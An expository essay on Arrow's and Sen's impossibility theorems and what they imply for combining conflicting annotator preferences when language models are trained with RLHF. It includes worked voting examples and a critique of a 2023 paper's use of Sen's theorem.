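# Impossibility theorems in social choice and the combining of diverse user preferences in language models

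## Preferences, voting rules and how language models learn from comparisons

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. It goes back to eighteenth-century arguments about elections. Its modern form dates from 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, proved that no procedure for ranking three or more options can meet a short list of conditions, each of which looks harmless on its own. In 1970 Amartya Sen added a theorem about personal freedom, which shows that a rule that lets even two people decide one matter each will, for some sets of preferences, conflict with a preference that everyone shares. Economists call such results impossibility theorems.

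The theorems are relevant to language models because of how developers train them. One model serves millions of people who want different things from it. Some prefer frank answers and others careful ones, and some want help with requests that others think the model should refuse. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers and train the model to produce answers that score well. When the judges disagree, training resolves the disagreement in some way, so every model trained like this relies on some rule for combining preferences, even if nobody deliberately chose it.

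### Rankings, profiles and rules

An alternative is one of the complete outcomes that people are comparing. For a language model, it can be a single answer to a prompt or a list of which answer each user gets. The list is more general because it can include different answers for different users. Arrow's alternatives were broader still, since each was a complete state of a society, covering everyone's goods and labour and even "the erection of statues to famous men".

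Each person ranks the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. The ranking must be complete (any two alternatives are comparable) and transitive (someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). A preference profile is the list of everyone's rankings. It records only the order of the alternatives, not the strength of people's preferences or the reasons for them. Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which can extend to how other people live, and he allowed rankings to reflect both. Many people feel that someone's preferences about matters that are none of their business should not count. Arrow replied that deciding which preferences count is itself a value judgement.

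An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into a collective ranking or choice. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses "social welfare function" for a rule that returns a full ranking and "social choice function" for one that returns a single winner. Arrow's theorem is about rules that return full rankings.

### One population, several winners

In an example from *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), three groups of annotators (the people whose judgements of model answers are used in training) rank three answers to the same prompt.

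| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | answer 1 | answer 2 | answer 3 |
| 45% | answer 2 | answer 3 | answer 1 |
| 25% | answer 3 | answer 1 | answer 2 |

In pairwise votes, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45, because the 30% and 25% groups both rank it higher. Answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, but answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each individual ranks the answers in a consistent order. Whichever answer the developer picks, a majority of annotators would have preferred a specific other one.

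Other rules do return a winner. Plurality counts only first choices, and answer 2 wins with 45%. The Borda count, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, gives an answer two points for each first place among three, one for each second place and none for a third. Per hundred annotators, answer 1 gets 85 points (60 from the first group and 25 from the last), answer 2 gets 120 and answer 3 gets 95, so answer 2 wins again. These points also measure how often an answer beats another candidate drawn at random, which is useful for language models. The rate is 60% for answer 2 (the average of 45% and 75%), 47.5% for answer 3 and 42.5% for answer 1.

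Plurality with a runoff selects answer 1 instead. Answers 2 and 1 have the most first choices and go to a second round, where answer 3's supporters switch to answer 1 and it wins 55 to 45. (Mishra writes that plurality selects answer 1 and a "simple majority rule" selects answer 2, which is the wrong way round under the standard definitions.) Answer 3 wins if a committee votes on 1 against 2 and then puts the winner up against 3, because 3 takes the final vote 70 to 30. Starting with a different pair produces a different winner, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

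Two developers could therefore collect the same rankings from the same annotators and end up with models that behave differently. Mishra concludes that developers should publish their voting rule along with the model, which seems right, though they can do this only if they know what the rule is.

The frequency of majority cycles is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become probable in large groups if every possible profile is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Real opinions are not spread evenly over all possible rankings. The 30/45/25 profile is best taken as an example of what can happen.

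### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors took particular voting methods and looked for faults. Arrow started from the other end, writing down properties that a rule ought to have and then working out which rules have them. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every logically possible profile.
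- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, also known as weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y. If two profiles agree on that pair, person by person, the two results must agree on it as well.
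- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else prefers.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule has all five properties when there are more than two alternatives and a finite group of at least two people.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Bob, and three answers, x, y and z, and it is similar to Arrow's original argument. Suppose that on some pair where they disagree, the collective ranking matches one person's preference, say Ann's: she prefers x to y, he prefers y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. By independence, it must do so in every profile where Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x. Now let Ann rank x first, y second and z third, and let Bob put y first and order x and z however he likes. The collective ranking puts x above y by the previous step, and y above z because both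 people prefer y to z. By transitivity, it puts x above z, whichever of the two Bob prefers. Independence then implies that x ranks above z whenever Ann prefers x to z. Repeating the argument with the letters exchanged gives the same result for every other pair, so Ann is a dictator.

The remaining possibility is a rule that declares a tie whenever the two people disagree about a pair. Suppose Ann ranks x, y, z and Bob ranks y, z, x, each from best to worst. They disagree about x and y, so those two tie. Both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z, and x must therefore rank above z too. But Ann and Bob also disagree about x and z, so the rule requires a tie there, which is a contradiction. With more people, the proof starts with a group whose shared preference decides the ranking of every pair and shows that a smaller group within it has the same power. It repeats this step until one person remains.

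Each of the familiar rules lacks at least one of the properties. Pairwise majority voting has every property except ordering, as the cycle above illustrates. Borda violates independence, as the 30/45/25 population shows. If the 45% group moves answer 3 from second place to last, its ranking becomes 2, 1, 3. Nobody has changed their mind about answer 1 against answer 2, yet answer 1 rises from 85 points to 130 while answer 2 stays at 120, so answer 1 now ranks above answer 2.

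Independence is the condition critics most often want to drop. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, arguing that how people ranked the dead candidate should not affect the result among the survivors. The example fits poorly because no one's preferences change in it, whereas the condition compares profiles in which they do. There is also a case for using the information that independence excludes. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to how they felt about Al Gore and George W. Bush, yet independence forbids a rule to use those opinions when it ranks Gore against Bush. But rules that violate the condition tend to reward tactical voting. Under Borda, a voter can sometimes help a favourite by insincerely ranking its main rival last.

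The theorem concerns what a rule does across all possible profiles, so a rule that fails one condition may fail it rarely. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets every condition. The theorem is therefore much narrower than a proof that fair collective decisions are impossible, which is how people sometimes cite it.

Unrestricted domain can also be more than a given problem requires. Suppose some answers differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. These preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along a common line, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. The preferences of the 30/45/25 population are not single-peaked along any line, because the middle one of three answers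 can never be anybody's last choice, and here each of the three is last for somebody. Preferences about length may well be single-peaked in practice, but this is less plausible for a disagreement that mixes politics, tone and willingness to help.

Arrow also restricted rules to using rankings, leaving out the strength of preferences, because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's utility with another's. If people instead grade each alternative on a common scale, a rule that orders alternatives by their median grade satisfies all five conditions (restated for grades, and with an odd number of people). But when people differ enough in what they would call "good", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a close relative of the theorem applies. Sen similarly found that numerical utilities help only if one person's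 units are comparable with another's.

Mishra takes the theorem to imply that there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model democratically, but Arrow proved something slightly different. He showed that no rule has all five properties, and left open how many rules are acceptable once a developer has decided which property to give up. The example is better evidence for Mishra's conclusion, because reasonable rules produce different winners in it. Mishra's point that non-dictatorship is a weak condition is better supported, since a rule that gave all the power to two annotators out of a thousand would satisfy it.

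Arrow called his conditions value judgements that "could be called into question". Developers can choose which of these conditions to satisfy, and they make such a choice when they use current training methods, mostly without stating it.

### How a model learns from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The account here follows the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and has four steps.

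Learning from comparisons begins with a model that has been trained to predict text and then trained further on worked examples. Annotators see a prompt x with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. If they rank more than two answers, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Each record in the resulting dataset holds the prompt, the winning answer y⁺ and the losing answer y⁻. In this standard form, the record does not identify the annotator.

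Next the developer fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives every answer to a prompt a numerical score. Scores have to be connected to choices somehow, and the usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. To find the scores, the developer adjusts the reward model until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss, a sum over all the records:

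L = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

A record adds little to the sum when the winning answer scores well above the losing one (0.13 for a two-point lead) and a lot when it scores lower (2.13 for a two-point deficit). The fitted function can score answers that no annotator has looked at, which is necessary because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts and answers.

In the third step the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution π over answers to each prompt, to produce answers with high scores. The fourth element is a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point π₀. In practice the two go together in one objective:

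maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation E is the average score over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from π₀. If training reaches the exact optimum, each answer has probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)), which is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

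That exponential matters when opinion is close. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely at the start, and 55% of annotators prefer answer 1. The best-fitting lead for answer 1 is log(55/45), about 0.2 points. With β = 1, the trained model gives answer 1 55% of the time, matching its support. With β = 10, it does so about 88% of the time. A slight majority among annotators becomes a strong tendency in the model because of a setting that has no obvious connection with voting.

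Disagreement enters at the second step, when the developer fits one score to everybody's choices. The Bradley–Terry formula has a single score r, with no index for individual people. On the usual reading, Halpern and colleagues explain, annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy observations of one underlying truth. This assumption is sensible for arithmetic problems, where tired annotators may make mistakes, and it has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. But a 55 to 45 split could come from a hundred people who share one faint preference and often misjudge it, or from two firm camps of 55 and 45. Both cases produce the same counts, and therefore the same loss and fitted scores. Asking the same people to compare the same pair again would help to tell the cases apart, because people in firm camps would repeat their choices more consistently.

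With the full 30/45/25 population, the vote counts are inconsistent with the assumption. To match the votes, answer 1 would have to score 0.20 points above answer 2, and answer 2 would have to score 1.10 above answer 3. Answer 1 would then lead answer 3 by 1.30, which implies that 79% of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 3, but only 30% do. No three scores can reproduce a cycle, however many comparisons the developer collects. Minimising the loss still produces three scores, and if every pair is compared equally often, they rank the answers in Borda order (2, then 3, then 1).

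## Sen's theorem: individual choice against unanimous preference

Majority voting, the Borda count and a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons all pool preferences on every question. For some questions this seems wrong. A person who wants pink walls at home should be able to have them even if most of the neighbourhood would prefer white, and nobody else should get a vote on whether someone sleeps on their back or their belly. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with this complaint about majority decision. He turned it into a very weak condition on aggregation rules and proved that even this condition conflicts with unanimity. (A Paretian is someone who accepts unanimity, which economists name after Vilfredo Pareto.)

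### The three conditions

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Geist, 2009), a lecture on Sen's paper of the same title, sets out three conditions. Two of them, unrestricted domain and unanimity, are also among Arrow's conditions. The third, minimal liberalism, requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of alternatives. A person is decisive over x and y if the collective ranking of that pair follows their strict preference, whatever anyone else prefers.

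Sen's theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and also keep its collective ranking free of cycles.

The two alternatives in a decisive pair are meant to differ only in something within one person's personal sphere, the matters that person may settle alone. For example, they might be two states of the world that are identical except for the colour of that person's walls. However, Suzumura (2007) points out in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* that the formal condition does not mention spheres. The theorem therefore holds for any two people who are each decisive over a pair, whether that power comes from privacy, property or expertise.

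Most liberals would want much more than one pair each for two people. The condition is still stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, because nobody can be a dictator if somebody else always prevails on some pair.

It also matters that the power holds "whatever anyone else prefers". Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, held that liberalism makes no general demand once a person's choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971), also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, replied that such a principle would protect people only as long as nobody objected, and so would add nothing to unanimity. He had in mind cases where someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion, and others think they should not.

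### Prude, Lewd and the book

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel with a long history of obscenity bans, and two people whom later writers usually call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

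Suzumura explains the two men's second choices. Prude would rather endure reading the book himself than risk what Lewd might do after reading it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would be even happier to see it educate a reactionary like Prude.

Each of them now gets to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so unanimity puts "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome the rule selects, one of the conditions requires another outcome to rank above it.

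Any two of these three judgements are consistent, but each pair has a different winner. With both rights, Lewd reads the book. With Prude's right and unanimity, no one reads it, and with Lewd's right and unanimity, Prude reads it. In the last two cases, the collective ranking is the same as that of the one person who still has a right. The theorem therefore needs two people with rights, because if only one person had any, a rule could copy that person's ranking and satisfy both their rights and unanimity.

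Weaker rights lead to the same problem. Suzumura notes that Prude needs only the power to refuse the book, and Lewd only the power to read it instead of leaving it unread. Neither needs the power to impose the opposite choice.

### The general proof

In the book example both rights involve the same alternative, the unread book. The theorem does not depend on this overlap. Suppose that person i decides between x and y, that person j decides between z and w, and that these are four different alternatives. Since the domain is unrestricted, the rule must be able to handle the following profile, with each ranking running from best to worst:

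- i ranks w, x, y, z.
- j ranks y, z, w, x.
- Everyone else, if there is anyone else, ranks w above x and y above z.

The conditions then settle four comparisons:

1. i prefers x to y, so x ranks above y.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so y ranks above z.
3. j prefers z to w, so z ranks above w.
4. Everyone prefers w to x, so w ranks above x.

This is a cycle through all four alternatives, and each of them has another one above it.

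Two cases remain. In the first, the pairs share one alternative, so that i decides between x and y and j between z and x. If i ranks x, y, z, j ranks y, z, x, and everyone else prefers y to z, then x ranks above y by i's right, y above z by unanimity, and z above x by j's right. This is the book example, where x is the unread book, y is Prude reading it and z is Lewd reading it. In the second case, both people decide the same pair. If they disagree about it, the rule must rank each alternative above the other. Every way of assigning the pairs therefore fails for some profile.

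Suzumura credits the profile with four alternatives to Julian Blau and calls it the "Two Meddlers Case". The same two rankings appear in *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020). There, for certain pairs, the rule may rank y above x only if every individual consents, so any one person can keep x above y. When x and z both have this protection against y and w, the profile produces the same cycle. A veto that everyone holds can therefore lead to the same cycle as a power that belongs to one named person. Curello and Sinander compare their negative result to Sen's, but they also find some natural constraints of this kind that a rule can satisfy.

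### Why the result does not follow from Arrow's theorem

The collective property that fails is acyclicity, which requires that no chain of strict collective preferences lead back to its starting point. If the collective ranking is complete, acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for every finite set of alternatives to contain at least one that ranks no lower than any other. Without acyclicity, the rule may have no defensible choice.

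Arrow made the stronger demand that the collective ranking be fully transitive, including its ties. If x ties with y, y ties with z, and x is above z, the ranking is not transitive, but it has no cycle, and x is still a reasonable choice.

A rule from the proof of Arrow's theorem shows the difference. It follows two people's preferences where they agree and declares a tie where they disagree. Its ties are not transitive, but it never produces a cycle, since a cycle of unanimous preferences would require each person's preferences to be cyclic. It also satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. Geist notes that, more generally, Arrow's other conditions are consistent once acyclicity replaces transitivity.

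The rule ranks Prude reading the book above Lewd reading it and treats every other pair of outcomes as tied, so it can either give the book to Prude or leave it unread. It avoids a cycle by giving neither Prude nor Lewd any rights. Prude's objection to reading the book only produces a tie. Weakening transitivity to acyclicity therefore gets around Arrow's theorem but not Sen's.

Sen's proof also doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence compares a rule's results for two different profiles, whereas Sen's proof considers only one. His theorem therefore applies even to rules that violate independence, such as the Borda count. Borda rankings never cycle and they respect unanimity, so the Borda count cannot make two people each decisive over a pair of alternatives. Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude rules that violate independence, so Sen's theorem cannot be a corollary of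 it.

Geist shows that the three conditions are compatible if we also drop acyclicity and require only a winner in each pairwise comparison, as long as no two people decide the same pair. In the book example, such a rule could follow all three judgements on pairs and choose "Prude reads it" when all three outcomes are available. But Prude's right would then protect him only when there were exactly two options. The natural fix is to forbid choosing any outcome that loses, by right or by unanimity, to another available outcome. The impossibility then returns, because each of the three outcomes loses to another and so none can be chosen.

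### Nosy preferences

Prude cares whether Lewd reads the book, and Lewd cares whether Prude does. These are nosy preferences, which concern what happens in someone else's personal sphere. A private preference concerns only what happens to the person who holds it.

Many "nosy" preferences are reasonable, although the word sounds like a criticism. Stanford's examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions, wanting to stop the disclosure of someone else's personal data, and caring whether others are treated fairly. The definition covers these as well as Prude's worries about Lewd.

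Sen's conflict cannot arise if people care only about their own affairs. Suppose that each alternative is a list with one entry per person, and that each person has rights over only their own entry and cares only about that entry. If one alternative ranks above another because of someone's right, that person is better off with it and everyone else is indifferent. If it ranks higher by unanimity, everyone is better off. A cycle of these rankings would therefore return to the same alternative with someone better off and no one worse off, which is impossible.

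The conflict also requires more than one person to care about what others do in their private lives. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would be indifferent between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, and he would rank reading it himself last. Lewd would still prefer Prude reading the book to reading it himself, but Prude would no longer share that preference. Lewd would then read the book, and none of the theorem's conditions would favour another outcome.

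Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, prove more generally that in every cycle that arises from rights and unanimity, each member of the group opposes at least one choice that somebody else makes by right. When unanimity supplies part of the cycle, this is because everyone agrees with the unanimous steps, so anyone who also accepted all the steps that others take by right would have cyclic preferences. Even in a group of a thousand people, one person who doesn't mind any of these choices is enough to break such a cycle, since some supposedly unanimous preference will then not be unanimous.

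Saari and Petron also show that for each person at least one of these objections is "strong", meaning that the person ranks some other alternative between the two in dispute. In the four-alternative profile, i ranks two alternatives between w and z, j's pair, and none between x and y, his own pair. This measure is not good evidence of how much people care, because it depends only on position. Adding a new alternative can turn a weak objection into a strong one without anyone feeling differently.

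Their explanation of where the cycle comes from is more convincing. When j decides between z and w, the rule ignores i's view of that pair and uses only i's preferences for w over x, x over y and y over z. If i had also preferred z to w, i's preferences would have formed a cycle, but the rule would have used the same information. The same is true of j's view of x and y. The rule therefore has to treat two people with consistent preferences just as it would treat two people who share the same cyclic preferences, for whom unanimity alone produces a cycle. Saari and Petron show that every example of Sen's theorem has this structure.

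They take the cycles as a sign that people's choices are imposing on others, and compare the situation to laws against loud music. The comparison goes too far in some cases, because it gives Prude's discomfort at Lewd's reading the same status as a neighbour's lost sleep. Sen replied to Hillinger and Lapham that a liberal principle should withstand exactly this sort of objection. Rankings show that someone objects, but not whether the objection is a good one.

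### When rights conflict with each other

In the book example, the two rights are compatible with each other, and the conflict appears only when unanimity is also required. This is partly because Sen's condition is so weak. A right to choose the colour of one's own walls covers many pairs of alternatives, since everybody else's walls could be any colour. With ten people and two colours, it covers 512 pairs (one for every combination of the other nine people's walls), and Sen's condition protects only one of them.

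Gibbard (1974), in *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, considered the broader right, which makes a person decisive over every pair of alternatives that differ only in that person's own matters. He proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain can grant this right, even if the rule need not respect unanimous preferences.

An example with just two neighbours shows why. Each paints their walls white or yellow. One, the conformist, wants the two colours to match, and the other, the non-conformist, wants them to differ. In the table, the conformist's colour comes first.

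| Current colours | Who wants to repaint | Colours that must rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| white, white | non-conformist | white, yellow |
| white, yellow | conformist | yellow, yellow |
| yellow, yellow | non-conformist | yellow, white |
| yellow, white | conformist | white, white |

Each row compares two outcomes that differ only in one person's walls, so that person's preference settles the ranking. The rankings form a cycle, so each of the four outcomes loses to another. The cycle does not depend on unanimity, because the neighbours disagree about every comparison. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

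It would be hard to avoid this problem by insisting on Sen's narrower condition. In a chapter that Suzumura wrote with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, the three find it unclear why anyone who accepts Sen's condition should object to Gibbard's. If the conformist may choose between white and yellow when the neighbour's walls are white, there is no obvious reason to withdraw the choice when they are yellow. (The same chapter argues that a right to choose a colour is really control over the colour, and not over the ranking of complete outcomes.)

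Suzumura reports a test, due to Gibbard and Michael Farrell, for whether a set of rights can conflict in this way. A loop is a path through pairs over which somebody has a right that returns to its starting point without repeating any other alternative. If there is a loop whose pairs do not all belong to one person, the rights conflict for some profile. If there is no such loop, the rights are compatible for every profile. The neighbours' four pairs form such a loop. In the book example, the two pairs share only the alternative in which nobody reads the book, so they form no loop, and the rights conflict only when unanimity is also required. The test requires no information about anybody's preferences, so someone designing a system of rights can apply it in advance.

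Gibbard also tried a weaker condition that protects only unconditional preferences. A person's preference for white walls then counts only if they would want white whatever colour the neighbour had. The conformist and the non-conformist have no unconditional preferences about their own walls, so their cycle disappears. Suzumura proves that these limited rights never conflict with each other, but they can still conflict with unanimous preferences.

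Suppose Ann always prefers white for her own walls and Bob always prefers yellow for his, but each cares even more that the other should choose the same colour as they would. With Ann's colour first, their rankings are:

- Ann: white–white, yellow–white, white–yellow, yellow–yellow.
- Bob: yellow–yellow, yellow–white, white–yellow, white–white.

Their rights rule out every outcome except white–yellow, in which both have the colour they like at home. Yet both prefer yellow–white, in which each lives with the colour they dislike and has the satisfaction of seeing the other do the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people who each act on their own preference reach a result that both like less than another available one. Ann and Bob would each gladly give up choosing their own colour if the other did too, and Gibbard proposed that people should be able to waive their rights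 in such cases.

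## Testing whether the theorem applies to a language model

Sen's theorem does not depend on what the alternatives are about, so applying it to a language model starts with specifying them. Each alternative may be a single answer that all users get, or a list of which answer each user gets. With two possible answers and ten users, there are two alternatives if everyone gets the same answer and 1,024 if answers can differ between users.

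Models sample their answers, so two people who send the same prompt may see different wording. If both answers come from the same probability distribution, neither person has any say over their own answer, so the difference in wording alone does not make this a per-user case.

The choice of alternatives determines what a right can cover. If each alternative is a list of answers, one per person, a right can cover just the answer that one person reads, but if the alternatives are shared answers, it covers what everybody reads. A right over a shared answer is therefore much harder to defend as a matter of personal freedom.

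### Mishra's impossibility claim

Mishra's 2023 paper, which supplied the 30/45/25 example, also applies Sen's theorem to RLHF, using shared answers. Each annotator has a "protected domain", a set of pairs of model outputs over which that person has a right. In the version of the theorem Mishra uses, the rule must not choose any output that loses to another by right or by unanimity, so a conflict means that every output is forbidden. Mishra suggests that the domain might protect an annotator's own definition of harmlessness, such as an expectation that the model avoid certain stereotypes about gender or race.

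Mishra concludes that democratic RLHF can let at most one annotator build private ethical preferences into a model regardless of what the others prefer. Mishra infers from this that no model trained this way can respect every user's private preferences, and that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension".

Mishra makes two policy proposals. The first is that developers should publish their voting rules in the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, so that auditors can compare models. Mishra would prefer all developers to agree on one rule, but admits that it is not obvious how they could. The second proposal is to build families of models that each suit a particular group or task, and to encourage smaller developers to do this work, because a single model supposedly cannot be aligned with everyone.

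### The example about a political party

The argument rests on an example with three outputs. Output 1 calls a political party, X, fascist. Output 2 says the party is not fascist, and output 3 says its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Annotator A dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Annotator B is happy to defend the party and ranks them 2, 3, 1.

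Mishra lets B decide between outputs 1 and 3, which puts 3 above 1, and between 2 and 3, which puts 2 above 3. Mishra then states that following only one annotator would violate unanimity, and declares an inconsistency.

The example contains no conflict. The only preference that A and B share is for output 3 over output 1, and B's decision already respects it, so the order 2, 3, 1 satisfies every demand. This order is B's own ranking. A rule can always copy one person's ranking when only that person has rights, and here B holds both rights. Mishra may have meant A to decide between outputs 1 and 3, as the remark that A "should not be forced to" take a side suggests, but the result would be the same because A also prefers 3 to 1.

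We can repair the example by following Sen's example about the book. A's ranking matches Prude's, with output 3 in place of the unread book, so B's ranking should match Lewd's, which means B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. A then decides between outputs 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3.

| Comparison | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | A's right | 3 above 1 |
| 1 against 2 | both agree | 1 above 2 |
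| 2 against 3 | B's right | 2 above 3 |

Now there is a cycle, and each output violates one of the demands. But the new B has odd preferences. B most wants the model to call the party fascist, next prefers that it deny this, and likes neutrality least. Someone who hates evasive answers might rank the outputs this way.

Another repair keeps Mishra's rankings and changes only the rights. If A decides between 1 and 2 and B decides between 2 and 3, the result is a cycle: 3 ranks above 1 by agreement, 1 above 2 by A's right, and 2 above 3 by B's right. These annotators are more believable, but it is less plausible that they would have these rights, since A alone would decide which of two opposite claims about a party ranks higher in a model that everybody uses.

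### Can a shared answer be anyone's private matter?

Both repairs meet the formal conditions of Sen's theorem, but neither gives a reason why A or B should have these powers. Sen's condition was attractive because people's walls are their own, whereas everyone who asks about party X reads the model's answer. A's wish to keep a political affiliation private doesn't justify A's power either, because users see only a statement by the model, which reveals nothing about A.

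*Single-crossing dominance* (2019), an earlier version of Curello and Sinander's paper, makes the same point about state surveillance. Sen's condition is sensible when the alternatives specify personal matters such as wallpaper, but for surveillance policy it would require at least two individuals to have dictatorial power over some aspect of how the state watches everyone. A shared answer about a political party is more like surveillance policy than wallpaper.

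Some shared answers do give one person a special claim. If strangers ask a model about Ann's medical history, the answer concerns her even though other people read it. Stanford's chapter on aggregation describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, called contextual integrity, in which five factors determine whether sharing information is appropriate: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information and the rules for its further use. A right of this sort could produce a genuine Sen conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben each want their own records kept private but want even more to see the other's exposed. Respecting their rights would keep both sets of records private, but both would prefer a model that disclosed everything. This conflict arises only if both people are spiteful, and it covers only prompts about them.

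A developer might also give people power over shared answers for reasons unrelated to privacy, for example by letting a doctor settle medical comparisons and a lawyer settle legal ones. The theorem covers these powers too, and the two specialists' decisions could form a cycle with a preference that the whole panel shares. But the developer can withdraw one of these powers without violating anyone's freedom, so the result here is a warning about organisational design.

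Shared answers also face a simpler obstacle that doesn't involve unanimity. Mishra describes a democratic method as one that treats every annotator the same. Social choice theory calls this condition anonymity, and it requires the result to stay the same when people exchange rankings. Suppose that Ann is decisive over x and y, and that she prefers x while Ben prefers y. The result must put x above y. If the two exchange rankings, Ann prefers y and the result must put y above x, but anonymity requires it to stay as it was. An anonymous rule therefore cannot make anyone decisive over any pair, so under Mishra's own idea of democracy the number of annotators with a protected domain is zero, not one.

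Anonymity is less clearly a good demand. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model a deployed AI system as a function that takes an input and the stated preferences of everyone the system affects, and returns an output. They doubt that anonymity is the right condition here, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They also note that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone's preferences.

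Equal treatment and individual rights are compatible when the outcome is a list with one entry for each user. Each user can decide their own entry, and no one has more power than anyone else. If Ann and Ben swap both their preferences and their places in the list, their answers swap places too.

### One answer each: Ann and Ben

The book example is a slightly misleading guide to the per-user case, because there is only one copy and at most one of the two men can read it. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) contrasts this with a model in which every person has a separate "world" and an action in one world leaves the others unchanged. Answers from a language model are mostly separate in this way. Giving Ann a candid answer doesn't stop Ben from getting one, so every combination is possible, as with the neighbours and their walls.

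Suppose Ann and Ben each ask a model for feedback on their writing, and the feedback can be mild or candid. Ann values mild feedback for herself at 1 and mild feedback for Ben at k. Ben values candid feedback for himself at 1 and candid feedback for Ann at k. They value everything else at 0. The positive number k measures how nosy they are.

If Ann and Ben each choose their own feedback, Ann picks mild because it adds 1 to her total whatever Ben gets, and Ben picks candid for the same reason. Each then has a total of 1. If they swapped answers, each would lose the 1 and gain k, so both prefer the swap exactly when k is greater than 1.

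With k = 3, the four lists have these values:

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 4 | 0 |
| mild | candid | 1 | 1 |
| candid | mild | 3 | 3 |
| candid | candid | 0 | 4 |

With k = 1/3, they have these:

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | mild | 4/3 | 0 |
| mild | candid | 1 | 1 |
| candid | mild | 1/3 | 1/3 |
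| candid | candid | 0 | 4/3 |

When k = 3, the conditions of Sen's theorem produce a cycle. With Ann's answer listed first, mild–candid ranks above mild–mild by Ben's right, mild–mild ranks above candid–mild by Ann's right, and candid–mild ranks above mild–candid because both prefer it. When k = 1/3, both prefer mild–candid to candid–mild, and mild–candid is also the result of their own choices. A rule could then satisfy every condition by ranking mild–candid first, followed by mild–mild, candid–candid and candid–mild. Ann and Ben still have nosy preferences, but these are too weak to cause a conflict.

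The number k compares two things that matter to the same person, so nobody has to compare Ann's feelings with Ben's. Ann and Ben don't need to be equally nosy, but both need a k above 1 to want the swap. If Ann's k is 3 and Ben's is 1/3, Ben refuses and the conflict disappears. If one user in ten had a k above 1 and users were paired at random, only one pair in a hundred like Ann and Ben would both want to swap.

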